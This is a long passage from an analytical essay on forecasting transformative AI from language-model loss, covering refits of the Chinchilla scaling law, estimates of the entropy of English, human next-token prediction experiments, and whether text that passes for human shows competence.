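Compression gives the same kind of bound, because a predictor that assigns a text the probability $q$ can be used to store it in about $-\log_2 q$ bits. The Hutter Prize is a competition to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, and its rules count the size of both the compressed file and the decompression program. By Liu's calculation, zip shrinks the file about threefold, while the winning entry in early 2024 shrank it by a factor of 8.88, or to 0.90 bits per character. Entries to a related benchmark without limits on the program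 had reached a factor of 9.35, or 0.86 bits per character. The file also contains timestamps and formatting code, so it isn't purely English text.

Chinchilla's loss is lower still, at 1.94 nats per token according to the original scaling law, or about 0.62 bits per character at Liu's conversion rate. This bound applies to Chinchilla's text, not Wikipedia, but it suggests that most of the older figures are high because the predictors were weak.

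The figures also come from different texts. Palada and Malone, in *Entropy Estimates for the Irish Language*, used English documents for comparison, and their best compression program needed 1.53 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.61 for the Constitution of Ireland and 1.20 for the European Union's data protection regulation. Zhong, Can and colleagues, in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, offer a theory of such differences that models a text as a hierarchy of meaningful chunks, down to single tokens. The model has one free parameter, which reflects the complexity of the text, and it gives Shannon's one bit per character as a special case. They used language models to measure the entropy of texts from children's books to modern poetry, and found that entropy rose with complexity.

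English has no single entropy. Shannon noticed that scientific writing was harder to predict than ordinary literary prose.

### Why there is no good lower bound

We can prove that the entropy is at most 0.86 bits by finding one predictor that achieves that loss. Proving that it is at least 0.5 bits is harder, because we would have to show that no possible predictor, including those nobody has thought of, could do better than 0.5 bits.

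One of Palada and Malone's tests illustrates the problem. They made a file of a million characters in which the $n$th character is 1 if the $n$th odd number is prime and 0 otherwise. About 15% of the characters are 1s, and a random sequence with that share of 1s would have an entropy of 0.607 bits per character. The best compression program needed 0.603. But a short program can generate the entire file, so someone who knows the rule needs almost no bits per character, which no one could infer from the compression results.

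Liu connects the difficulty to the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The complexity of a text is defined as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A computer can run all possible programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the text so far. This length can only decrease, and it eventually reaches the true complexity, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that prints the text may still be running. No general procedure can produce lower bounds that rise to the true complexity.

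Strictly speaking, this concerns the complexity of one text, whereas entropy is a property of a source that produces texts at random. We can calculate a source's entropy exactly if we know the rules that generate its output, as with coin flips. Nobody knows the rules for English, so lower bounds rely on strong assumptions about them. Fitting a constant like $E$ avoids the need to know the rules, but it assumes that the loss will keep following the same formula at unlimited scale.

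### The constant in the scaling law

The values of $E$ from Hoffmann and colleagues (1.69 nats per token) and Besiroglu and colleagues (1.82) differ mostly because of a mistake in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over their models instead of summing it, which caused the optimizer to stop before it found the best values. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. They also rounded the exponents in their paper, and because these apply to numbers in the billions and trillions, writing 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

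There are two good reasons to prefer the refit. It matches the reconstructed data better, even after the rounding is undone. It also implies that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their two other methods support. Their published formula implies about 70.

Substituting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens into the refit gives

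$$L - E = \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 0.081 + 0.075 = 0.157$$

The original rounded constants give a reducible loss of $0.083 + 0.163 = 0.247$ nats. Chinchilla's total loss, which can be observed, is nearly the same under both fits (1.97 nats on the refit and 1.94 on the original), but the fits differ in how much of it is reducible. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 740 tokens to detect Chinchilla on the refit and 470 on the original.

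The next table repeats the compute calculation for a reducible loss of 0.0055 nats with both versions of the original fit, the refit, and a variant of the refit.

| Fit | $E$ (nats) | Data exponent $\beta$ | Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats) | Compute for 0.0055 nats (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.25 | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.285 | 0.23 | $1.5 \times 10^{34}$ |
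| Refit | 1.817 | 0.366 | 0.16 | $8 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Refit with five outliers | 1.89 | 0.452 | 0.12 | $4 \times 10^{30}$ |

The refit lowers the compute requirement by a factor of more than 300. $E$ doesn't enter this calculation directly, but it affects the four constants that do, because all five are fitted together. If the floor is higher, the observed losses are closer to it, so the curve has to approach it faster, which reduces the data needed. The refitted model would train on $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ tokens instead of $2.2 \times 10^{18}$, with about half as many parameters.

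The last row shows the fit when it includes five training runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of comparable runs. All five had very few tokens per parameter, but nobody knows why their losses were so high. Including them raises $E$ to 1.89. That increase of 0.07 nats is 13 times the margin, though it hardly affects the argument that the original fit was wrong.

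Even without the outliers, the standard error of $E$ is 0.03 nats. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it to 0.0055 would take about 30 times as many training runs, or about 7,000, assuming the formula is exactly right. The reconstructed data couldn't support such precision anyway, because Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses off the colors of dots in a figure, which is accurate to about 0.01 nats. The color scale also starts at a loss of 2.00, so the estimate of $E$ is almost 0.2 nats below the lowest losses on it.

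The refit, which Barnett and Besiroglu both worked on, doesn't refute the Direct Approach. They had already cautioned in their 2023 paper that their results assume both the form of the scaling law and its exact constants. A correction of two or three orders of magnitude is also small compared with the uncertainty about the slowdown and the length of text. But the correction assumes that the best-fitting $E$ is the entropy, and the consequences are worse if it isn't.

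### What an error in the floor does

Suppose that the refit correctly describes the limit of transformers, and that the true entropy of the text is 1.69. Then a model's KL divergence from human text is not its reducible loss but

$$L - H = (L - E) + (E - H) = (L - E) + 0.13$$

More parameters and data shrink the first term and leave the second alone, so the divergence never falls below 0.13 nats. An ideal judge would need about 17 tokens to reach 90% confidence, however large the model. With a slowdown of 53,

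$$k \le \frac{53 \times 2.197}{0.13} \approx 900 \text{ tokens}$$

which is less than a sixth of an average scientific paper. At $8 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, where a forecaster with the refitted constants would expect the model to pass for human over 21,000 tokens, the true figure would be about 860.

A much smaller error than 0.13 can cause this. If $E$ exceeds the entropy by just 0.0055 nats, the divergence is always greater than 0.0055, and a model can approach 21,000 tokens but never reach it. The upper bound on compute for transformers is then infinite, and the finite number from the formula is not a bound.

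The opposite error is less harmful. If a forecaster uses the original fit and the true entropy is 1.82, Chinchilla's divergence is about 0.12 nats instead of 0.25, so it is closer to human text than the forecaster thinks. The formula predicts that a model trained with about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would reach a loss of 1.82 and that larger models would go below it. No model can have an expected loss below the entropy, so the curve would have to flatten first. Experiments could reveal this mistake, because $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is only slightly more than Liu's figure for GPT-4. If $E$ is too high, however, transformer losses can follow the fitted curve perfectly, so measuring them may not reveal the error.

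### Whether the entropy levels off

One reason $E$ could exceed the entropy is that models can use only a limited amount of earlier text. Shannon's experiments stopped at about 100 letters of context, and he took the results to mean that the entropy was approaching a plateau. Hilberg later argued that the same data also fit a curve that declines as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preceding characters. If that decline continued forever, the entropy rate of English would be zero, meaning that the next character would become almost certain given enough context.

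Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, followed the curve about a hundred times further. They gave four language models tens of thousands of passages from the web and measured the loss per character at each position. The loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The fourth, which the researchers had trained themselves on far less data, did somewhat worse but showed the same pattern. The loss also showed no plateau on Wikipedia articles, though it seemed to reach one on poems.

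The decline is uneven across the text. As the context grows, a larger fraction of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, and this accounts for about half of the drop in the models' average uncertainty. A plausible example is a name that an article has already spelled out several times.

A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so a loss that falls with more context doesn't prove that the entropy falls too. The extra context might only reduce errors in the model's predictions. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance and found small but significant correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. On web text these correlations decay very slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.12. Chains of short-range dependence can also produce correlations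 at a distance, so the correlations alone don't show that the entropy keeps falling. Together with the falling losses, however, they make a plateau in the entropy before 10,000 characters unlikely for this kind of text.

Hilberg's stronger claim remains open. If entropy fell as $1/\sqrt{N}$, its value at 10,000 characters would be a tenth of its value at 100. The measured losses fall much more slowly, although Scheibner and colleagues consider them consistent with a limit of zero.

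A weaker version of the hypothesis allows for a positive floor. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, states it for the total entropy of the first $t$ tokens:

$$H(X_1,\dots,X_t) \approx h\,t + c\,t^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $h$ is the entropy rate, $c$ is a constant, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law. Dividing by $t$ gives an entropy per token of $h + c\,t^{\beta-1}$. Estimates from a compression program put $\beta$ at about 0.8 in a wide range of languages, so the excess over $h$ shrinks as $t^{-0.2}$. Halving this excess requires 32 times as much text, and cutting it to a tenth requires 100,000 times as much. Even if a floor exists, a measurement at any practical length could be well above it.

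For the Direct Approach, the limit at infinity matters less than the entropy within the text the judge reads. Suppose a judge reads 21,000 tokens from a model that can only take the last few thousand into account. Human writers refer back further than that, and an ideal judge would notice when the model doesn't. If the entropy per character drops by another 0.0018 bits between the model's context length and the judge's 21,000 tokens, that difference uses up the entire margin. A longer context window would fix this problem, but the scaling law describes models with the shorter one.

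### Deriving the curve from the statistics of language

If a theory could predict the loss curve from measurements on the text, researchers wouldn't have to infer the floor from the bend of the curve alone. Two recent theories do part of this. Cagnetta and colleagues start from the idea that a model can use a token $n$ positions back only if it has seen enough text to detect that tokens at that distance are related. They measure two properties of a body of text:

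- The entropy of the next token falls toward its limit $H_\infty$ as $n^{-\gamma}$ when the model sees $n$ preceding tokens.
- The strongest correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

With $P$ training tokens, the random noise in an estimated correlation is about $1/\sqrt{P}$. A correlation is detectable when it exceeds the noise, so the usable context grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within that range, its remaining error comes mostly from the context it can't use yet, and

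$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The formula has no adjustable constants. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are $\gamma = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.19. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.27 and 0.94, which give 0.14. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers of two common designs from scratch on both collections and found that the losses followed the predicted slopes closely.

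Dębowski starts from Zipf's law, the observation that the $k$th most common word in a language has a frequency of roughly $1/k$. His argument is easiest to follow in a toy example he calls the Santa Fe process. It has an endless list of facts, each with a yes-or-no answer permanently fixed by a coin flip. Each statement in a text picks a fact at random, common ones more often than rare ones, and reports its answer. The answer gives the reader one bit of information the first time a fact comes up and none after that. New facts appear less and less often as the text goes on, so the average information per statement declines as a power law and never quite reaches its floor. Training text has the same effect for a model, since the answers it contains give the model no new information when they come up again. Dębowski proves that under certain assumptions, the exponent for training data can't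 be larger than $1 - \beta$, which is 0.2 if his $\beta$ is 0.8.

Neither theory gives a value for the floor, but their exponents for data (0.14, 0.19 and at most 0.2) are lower than those in the fits to the Chinchilla data (0.28 to 0.45). In those fits, a lower exponent always goes with a lower $E$, so if loss on web text approaches the floor as slowly as the theories imply, all the published values of $E$ are probably too high.

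This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Cagnetta and colleagues tested two fairly small datasets, one synthetic, in experiments where only the amount of data limited the models. Dębowski's bound relies on an exponent from a compression program. His theory also predicts that the exponent for data is no larger than the one for parameters, but he notes that early scaling experiments found the reverse.

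### The objection that the floor belongs to the model

A commenter on Barnett's post about the method objected that the irreducible loss need not have anything to do with the entropy of text. The commenter argued that it is the loss one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would reach in the limit, and that a different architecture would have a different one.

Barnett agreed, but answered that $E$ should equal the entropy if the space of functions a model can represent is large enough. The entropy of a language can be defined as the limit of the losses of ever more capable models, and the scaling law takes a very similar limit. He conceded that nobody can be sure the losses of Hoffmann and colleagues' models would converge to the entropy, and that the models' limited context window is a reason to think they wouldn't. He had used their constants because they were the best available,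 and his main purpose was to explain the method.

Palada and Malone found that a fitted floor can depend heavily on the predictor. They compressed longer and longer stretches of each document, fitted a power law plus a constant to the results, and took the constant as the entropy, much as one does with $E$. For the English text of the data protection regulation, six compression programs gave constants between 1.06 and 1.98 bits per character. The program with the lowest constant compressed the full document less well than another did, so the constants don't rank the programs correctly. On a file of random bits, where the right answer is 1, the constants ranged from 1.05 to 1.28.

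Language models are much better predictors than these programs, and there is some evidence that they resemble one another more than the programs do. Scheibner and colleagues found that models from three different organizations had nearly identical losses at long contexts, and Cagnetta and colleagues got about the same $\gamma$ from three variants of the transformer. This makes it more plausible that the losses reflect the text and not the peculiarities of one model. But all of these models are transformers, so they could all miss the same patterns in the text, and agreement to within the width of a line on a plot is much looser than 0.0018 bits per character.

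Barnett's reply successfully defends the idea that the entropy is the loss floor for some sufficiently general class of models. But it doesn't justify the compute estimates, which combine that floor with the other four constants. Those constants describe how fast one family of transformers approaches its own limit. A more general class would have its own constants, which nobody has measured.

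## What human-level loss means when people predict text badly

In these forecasts, "human-level loss" can mean the loss a person gets when predicting text, the entropy of the text people write, or the loss at which a model's text passes for a person's. These definitions give very different thresholds.

| Meaning | Who does what | Example (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Human predictive loss | A person predicts what other people wrote | 4.05 |
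| Entropy | A perfect predictor does the same | 1.82 |
| Passing loss | A model writes, and a judge tries to tell its text from human text | 1.82 + 0.0055 |

The human loss of 4.05 nats per token comes from Cover and King's betting experiment, where people had a loss of 1.3 bits per character, converted at 4.5 characters per token. The 1.82 is the irreducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla scaling law, taken as the entropy, and 0.0055 is the margin above it in the Direct Approach's worked example. These figures describe different texts, so the gaps between them are approximate. But no predictor can have a loss below the entropy, so the human loss and the loss at that margin must both be higher.

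The refitted formula gives a loss of about 4.05 for a model with 40 million parameters and 800 million training tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the model is slightly smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Training it takes about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, while reaching the passing loss takes $8 \times 10^{31}$. A forecaster who confuses the two meanings of human-level loss can therefore misjudge the required compute by more than 14 orders of magnitude.

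### People against small models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and models predicted the same web text. The 60 players came from the staff and advisors of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and from a Facebook group, and were paid \$30 an hour. Each player went through a random passage one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right answer. Together they made 18,530 guesses.

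The players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, scored higher than every player. An earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite found similar human accuracy on a podcast transcript, where 50 people together got 28% and GPT-2 got 36%.

Tokenization may explain part of the gap between people and models, since people don't think in tokens. The website rejected strings that weren't tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of questions whose answers players couldn't enter, such as line breaks. But players could still lose points by guessing a whole word where the tokenizer had split it. Among the 62% of tokens that were complete words, the gap was considerably smaller. It's unclear how much of this was due to tokenization, because looking only at complete words also removes many rare names, which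 models know much better than people do.

Practice didn't help much. Seven players made over 500 guesses each, which took them roughly five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%.

### Working out a person's probabilities

Accuracy depends only on the top guess, whereas loss depends on the probability assigned to the token that came next. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking only about the correct one would give it away. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked 54 people to compare tokens in pairs. Each round showed up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token. One was correct and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the correct one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

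Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability because all the probabilities add up to 1. If $h(x)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$, and $y$ is the token that came next, then

$$h(y) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose "Rain fell all" could continue only with "night", "day" or "week", and a person thinks "night" is twice as likely as "day" and four times as likely as "week". The ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.75, so this person gives "night" a probability of 1/1.75, or 0.57. If "night" is correct, the loss is 0.56 nats.

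The real sum has about 50,000 terms, but most are tiny. The researchers sampled only about ten alternatives per passage from GPT-2 small, which mostly produces likely tokens, and weighted the ratios to correct for this selection. They also pooled all the players' answers as if every player assigned the same probabilities.

When a model proposes the alternatives, a player who thinks the model writes just like a person should answer 50% every time, even when one candidate is much more common than the other. To avoid this problem, the study used a scoring rule under which the best strategy was to ignore where the alternatives came from, but some players found the rule hard to understand.

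The researchers put GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and a two-layer model (14 million) through the same procedure, rounding their answers to the same 11 values. The estimated human perplexity was higher than both models'. It was still higher when the researchers repeatedly left out a random half of the players, and also when they used only whole-word tokens.

This experiment partly measures how well people handle probabilities. If a player who knows the language well gives a 1% chance to words that come up 10% of the time, this error alone adds at least 0.14 nats to the expected loss at such positions, nearly as much as Chinchilla's whole reducible loss on the refit. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that poor calibration probably explains part of the high human perplexity. But the method also probably made people look better than they were, because with so few sampled alternatives it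 underestimates the loss of any predictor, and more so for one that differs a lot from GPT-2 small. The researchers conclude only that human perplexity is high and that they have no good way to measure it precisely.

### Whether the contest is fair

Critics of the experiments pointed out that we call a Go program superhuman when it beats the best of many players, who have trained for years. Nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens, and we can learn little about what a champion could do from people with five hours of practice.

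The researchers partly concede this. In the first version of their paper, *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), they said people were consistently worse than even GPT3-Ada, a small version of GPT-3. In the abstract of the 2024 revision, they instead name GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large as models that beat people, and in the discussion they allow that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. They still think it very unlikely that even the best humans could beat substantially larger models.

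Who is right matters little for forecasting. If an exceptionally good human predictor could match GPT-3, the threshold for human-level loss would move up by a few model sizes, to a model that couldn't do research either.

A deeper objection is that the games test deliberate guesses, while a reader's brain may predict the next word quickly and well even if the reader can't put a probability on it. If so, people could predict text much better than their scores in either game show.

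### What reading times add

Researchers can study these implicit predictions through reading times, because people read predictable words faster. They take a language model's surprisal at each word, the same $-\log q$ that makes up its loss, and add it to a statistical model that already predicts reading time from other influences. If the language model's predictions resemble the readers', adding its surprisal should improve the statistical model's fit a lot.

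In early studies, models with lower loss also fit human reading times better. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) review how this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onward, which used larger transformers and more training data. They reproduce both trends in two datasets, where the fit gets better as models improve, up to a point, and then gets worse. In one dataset, people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story or article, and in the other, a camera tracked people's eyes as they read newspaper editorials. One study that Oh and Linzen cite found the best fit at about two billion training tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion.

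*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that lower perplexity always meant a worse fit to human reading times across five GPT-Neo models and eight from another family. The larger models especially underpredicted the time people spend on names. Oh and Linzen give the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers slow down there because they never learned where he was born or have forgotten.

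Models also have a much better memory for the text in front of them. When a passage repeats, a large model gives the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately and don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the first occurrence perfectly. Both advantages lower a model's loss. Knowing where Elvis was born or remembering a minor character from 200 pages ago may help with some kinds of work, but neither is the same as being able to reason like the person who wrote the text.

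This supports the view that models predict better than people even when nobody has to state a probability, but it isn't conclusive, because reading times reflect more than prediction. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites evidence that word frequency alone can explain much of the effect of surprisal. Large models' surprisal might fit reading times badly because it tracks raw frequency less closely, and not because readers are poor predictors. Rereading also affects reading times. In sentences like "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", readers first take the dog to be what the hiker found and have to start over. According to *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a US National Science Foundation summary of research it funded, people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part, while no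 model predicted more than 29 milliseconds.

The reversal also depends on how researchers measure human expectations. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences and the next words that at least 100 people had supplied for each. They compared these answers with the probabilities from models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and larger models generally matched people better. Even so, the best model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to a word that three out of four people had chosen. The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the trend could reverse in larger ones.

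These results are consistent if larger models get better at guessing which words make sense to people while also learning facts and phrases that people don't know. A model can then have a lower loss than any person without its predictions ever having matched a person's, so no single loss value marks the point where a model predicts like a human.

### Where a human perplexity of 12 came from

In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro gave a popular estimate of human perplexity, about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Contrary to the guessing experiments, this suggests that people predict text much better than GPT-3.

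The 12 comes from Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They took the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences and had 24 language models complete them by choosing the most probable word at every step. Given "Wednesday was the first day at school for", a simple model continued with "the first time in the first time in the". Then 288 people rated a mix of the completions and the original sentences from 0 ("clearly unhuman") to 3 ("clearly human").

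A model's score was the number of its sentences that judges rated 3, divided by the number they rated 0. The best model scored 3.51 and had a perplexity of 33.6. The original sentences scored 7.95. To convert that score into a perplexity, Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores against the logarithm of their perplexities, then extended it. The curve reached 7.95 at a perplexity of 12.

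Shlegeris and colleagues reject this extrapolation mainly because it goes so far beyond the data. The fit looks good overall, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.95, but many of the models are weak, with scores below 1. Among the better models, where the extrapolation starts, perplexity and score are only loosely related. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a worse perplexity of 39.8 scored 2.91. Omohundro's comparison also mixes two datasets, which Shlegeris and colleagues consider a smaller problem.

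The target of 7.95 means that judges called about eight human sentences clearly human for every one they called clearly unhuman. Shen and colleagues attribute these mistakes to unfamiliar content, technical terms and badly processed text. If the judges had made no such mistakes, the human score would have been infinite, and no perplexity would have been low enough to match it. The estimate therefore depends on how often judges misjudge human sentences, which is unrelated to how well people predict text.

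The figure of 12 has been used for three different quantities. It is an estimate of the passing loss for half a sentence of newspaper text. Shen and colleagues supported it by pointing out that Shannon's lower bound works out to a word perplexity of 11.8, but that is a bound on the entropy. By the time the figure appeared next to GPT-3's perplexity, it was being treated as a human predictive loss, although nobody in the study predicted a word.

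Taken at face value, a per-word perplexity of 12 isn't a demanding threshold. At 5.5 characters per word, it equals 0.65 bits per character, and Chinchilla's loss on its own text was already about 0.62.

### Which forecasts this affects

If human-level loss means the loss people achieve when predicting text, small models passed that threshold by the early 2020s. Those models could barely keep a few paragraphs coherent, let alone do research, so reaching human predictive loss is not sufficient for transformative capability.

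Shlegeris and colleagues explain why people can write better than GPT-2 while predicting worse. A person can write coherently by finding a single good continuation, but predicting well requires the right probability for every continuation that anyone might have written. That takes broad knowledge and attention to details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. A model can lower its loss a lot by learning, for instance, which websites write "email" and which write "e-mail".

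The forecast most affected is the 2020 calculation that GPT-3 had about twice a person's error and needed about 2 million times more compute to catch up. GPT-3 was already better than people at predicting web text in general. The calculation reached the opposite conclusion because it relied on LAMBADA, which includes only passages whose last word people could guess. Any forecast that uses 12 as human perplexity has the same problem.

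People's poor text prediction is less of a problem for Barnett's 2021 extrapolation than the label "human-level" suggests, because its target was the entropy of English. The problem doesn't affect Finnveden's forecast, which defines human level by benchmark scores and uses loss only to estimate compute.

A commenter objected to the Direct Approach, asking why a loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens worse than probably any GPT model. Barnett replied in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that his method "has almost nothing to do with" human token prediction. It is based on whether people can tell a model's long outputs from human ones, and he expected the two approaches to give very different results.

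His reply is correct. The formula for the threshold doesn't include human predictive loss. Barnett and Besiroglu make the comparison with human behavior, as a trained expert would judge it. Small models beat people at guessing tokens, but this doesn't count against the threshold, because those models were far from reaching it.

Poor human prediction still matters for the slowdown because a real judge, unlike the ideal one, has only rough expectations about human text. Suppose the judge predicts about as well as GPT-Neo-1.3B. On one large collection of text, Shlegeris and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.8 for that model and 12.5 for the larger GPT-J, a difference of 0.36 nats. The entropy can't be higher than GPT-J's loss, so the judge's predictions are at least 0.36 nats from perfect. That is about 65 times the 0.0055 nats that separate the model's text from human text at the threshold.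 Such a judge could still notice a blunder but would miss most of the subtler evidence. A judge who could consult a good language model would miss much less, which would reduce the slowdown and raise the compute requirement. The passing loss therefore depends on the tools the judge may use, so a forecast needs to specify them.

The meaning of human-level loss also depends on whose writing the model has to match. The KL divergence compares the model with the full range of human text in the data. No single person could meet that standard. If an ideal judge read one columnist's articles as if they were a random sample of the web, the judge would soon notice that they all had the same author. A model at the passing loss can imitate everyone, which is more than human-level in any ordinary sense.

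## Whether text that passes for human text shows competence

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett argues that a model is competent if its text passes for human text. If a model's papers contained more mistakes than a scientist's, a judge could tell the two apart by looking for mistakes. So if nobody can tell them apart by any method, the model has no such defects.

Inferring competence from text that passes for human text is valid if the two are exactly indistinguishable and the judge can use any method. The forecasts, however, rely on a judge with limited skill and a loss that is only close to the irreducible loss, so passing guarantees much less about competence.

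### From a parlor game to a lifetime of letters

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Questions can cover almost any field, but looks and voice don't count. Turing considered it a very strong objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, but answered that this needn't trouble us if some machine does play the game well.

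Even if passing for human shows competence, a competent system can still fail to pass, as a Go program does if it plays too well. Turing noted the reverse case, in which slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine that adds perfectly may have to hide that ability to pass for human. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer, after about 30 seconds, is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

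Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about computers, not a pass mark. Harnad dismisses all such percentages as "numerology" in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), which Barnett and Besiroglu cite for their premise. In his version of the test, the machine is a pen pal that must be indistinguishable from a human to any judge, for a lifetime. He argues that we would conclude that a lifelong pen pal had a mind without ever having seen them, so it would be arbitrary to demand more from a machine whose letters were just as good.

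This defends the premise much better than a five-minute chat could, but it requires far more than the forecasts do. A 500-token letter every week for 50 years comes to 1.3 million tokens, about 62 times the 21,000 in the Direct Approach's worked example. With the same slowdown of 53 and the original Chinchilla constants, the compute requirement rises from $3 \times 10^{34}$ to about $10^{46}$ FLOP. Even then, Harnad thinks letters test only part of what people can do, because a computer pen pal couldn't tell you the color of a flower you had enclosed.

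### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that no behavior, however good, is enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. A machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what the interrogator has typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any one-hour test and could pass a longer one with a longer list.

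He also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. This man counts as a grandmaster under the test that Barnett and Besiroglu propose for chess.

Barnett and Besiroglu could reply that they need competence only in a functional sense. If the machine answers every question as well as Aunt Bertha would, an employer who wants Aunt Bertha's answers has no reason to care how the machine produces them. This reply holds for many jobs but not for research, because if Block's machine printed a proof of a new theorem, one of its programmers would already have proved it.

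In practice, no language model could store every sensible conversation, as Block's machine does. Even if every token allowed only two sensible choices, there would be $2^{300}$ possible conversations of 300 tokens, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model in the worked example has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ parameters, so it would have to produce most of its text by some more general method. Block's example shows that passing doesn't logically require competence, but it gives little reason to expect a real model to pass without competence over long texts. A more serious problem for the forecasts is how much incompetence a small reducible loss allows.

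### The price of a false lemma

Suppose that one step of a mathematical proof requires the word "increasing". Human authors always write it there, while a model writes "increasing" or "decreasing" with equal probability and otherwise matches human authors. Half of the model's papers then contain a false lemma, and everything that depends on the lemma is worthless. The model's extra loss at that word is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is 0.00012 nats per token when averaged over a paper of 5,600 tokens.

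The worked example allows 0.0055 nats per token, or about 31 nats per paper. A model could therefore guess with even odds at 44 such steps in every paper and still meet the threshold. It would get all 44 right in about one paper in 18 trillion.

Now take a model whose proofs are always correct but which has a verbal habit. Once in every sentence of 25 tokens, human authors choose between two equally good wordings, each half the time, and the model picks the first one 99% of the time. Its KL divergence from human text is

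$$\frac{1}{25}\left(0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right) \approx 0.065 \text{ nats per token}$$

which is about 12 times the allowed margin. By the formula for the threshold, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would identify this model after about 1,800 tokens, a third of a paper.

A model that writes worthless papers can pass for human when one that writes sound papers does not. This is because KL divergence weights each difference between model and human text by how much it helps tell the two apart, regardless of whether the difference ruins a proof or is only a repeated phrase.

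Real models seem unlikely to fail as in the example of the 44 coin tosses, because their remaining error is spread over many tokens, and a model that was nearly perfect everywhere else would hardly be guessing blindly at the crucial steps. But training rewards a model equally for removing a nat of error anywhere in the text, so nothing makes it learn the crucial steps first, and they are probably among the hardest to learn. The premise therefore needs an assumption, beyond the loss itself, about the order in which models learn things.

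### Which judge the premise needs

Requiring an ideal judge would largely solve this problem. With a slowdown of 1 and the same 21,000 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.0001 nats per token. That leaves 0.59 nats for a whole paper, less than the entropy of a fair coin toss. But reaching that loss takes about $5 \times 10^{45}$ FLOP on the original constants, or $4 \times 10^{41}$ on the refit. The threshold looks reachable because the human judge's slowdown lets defects through.

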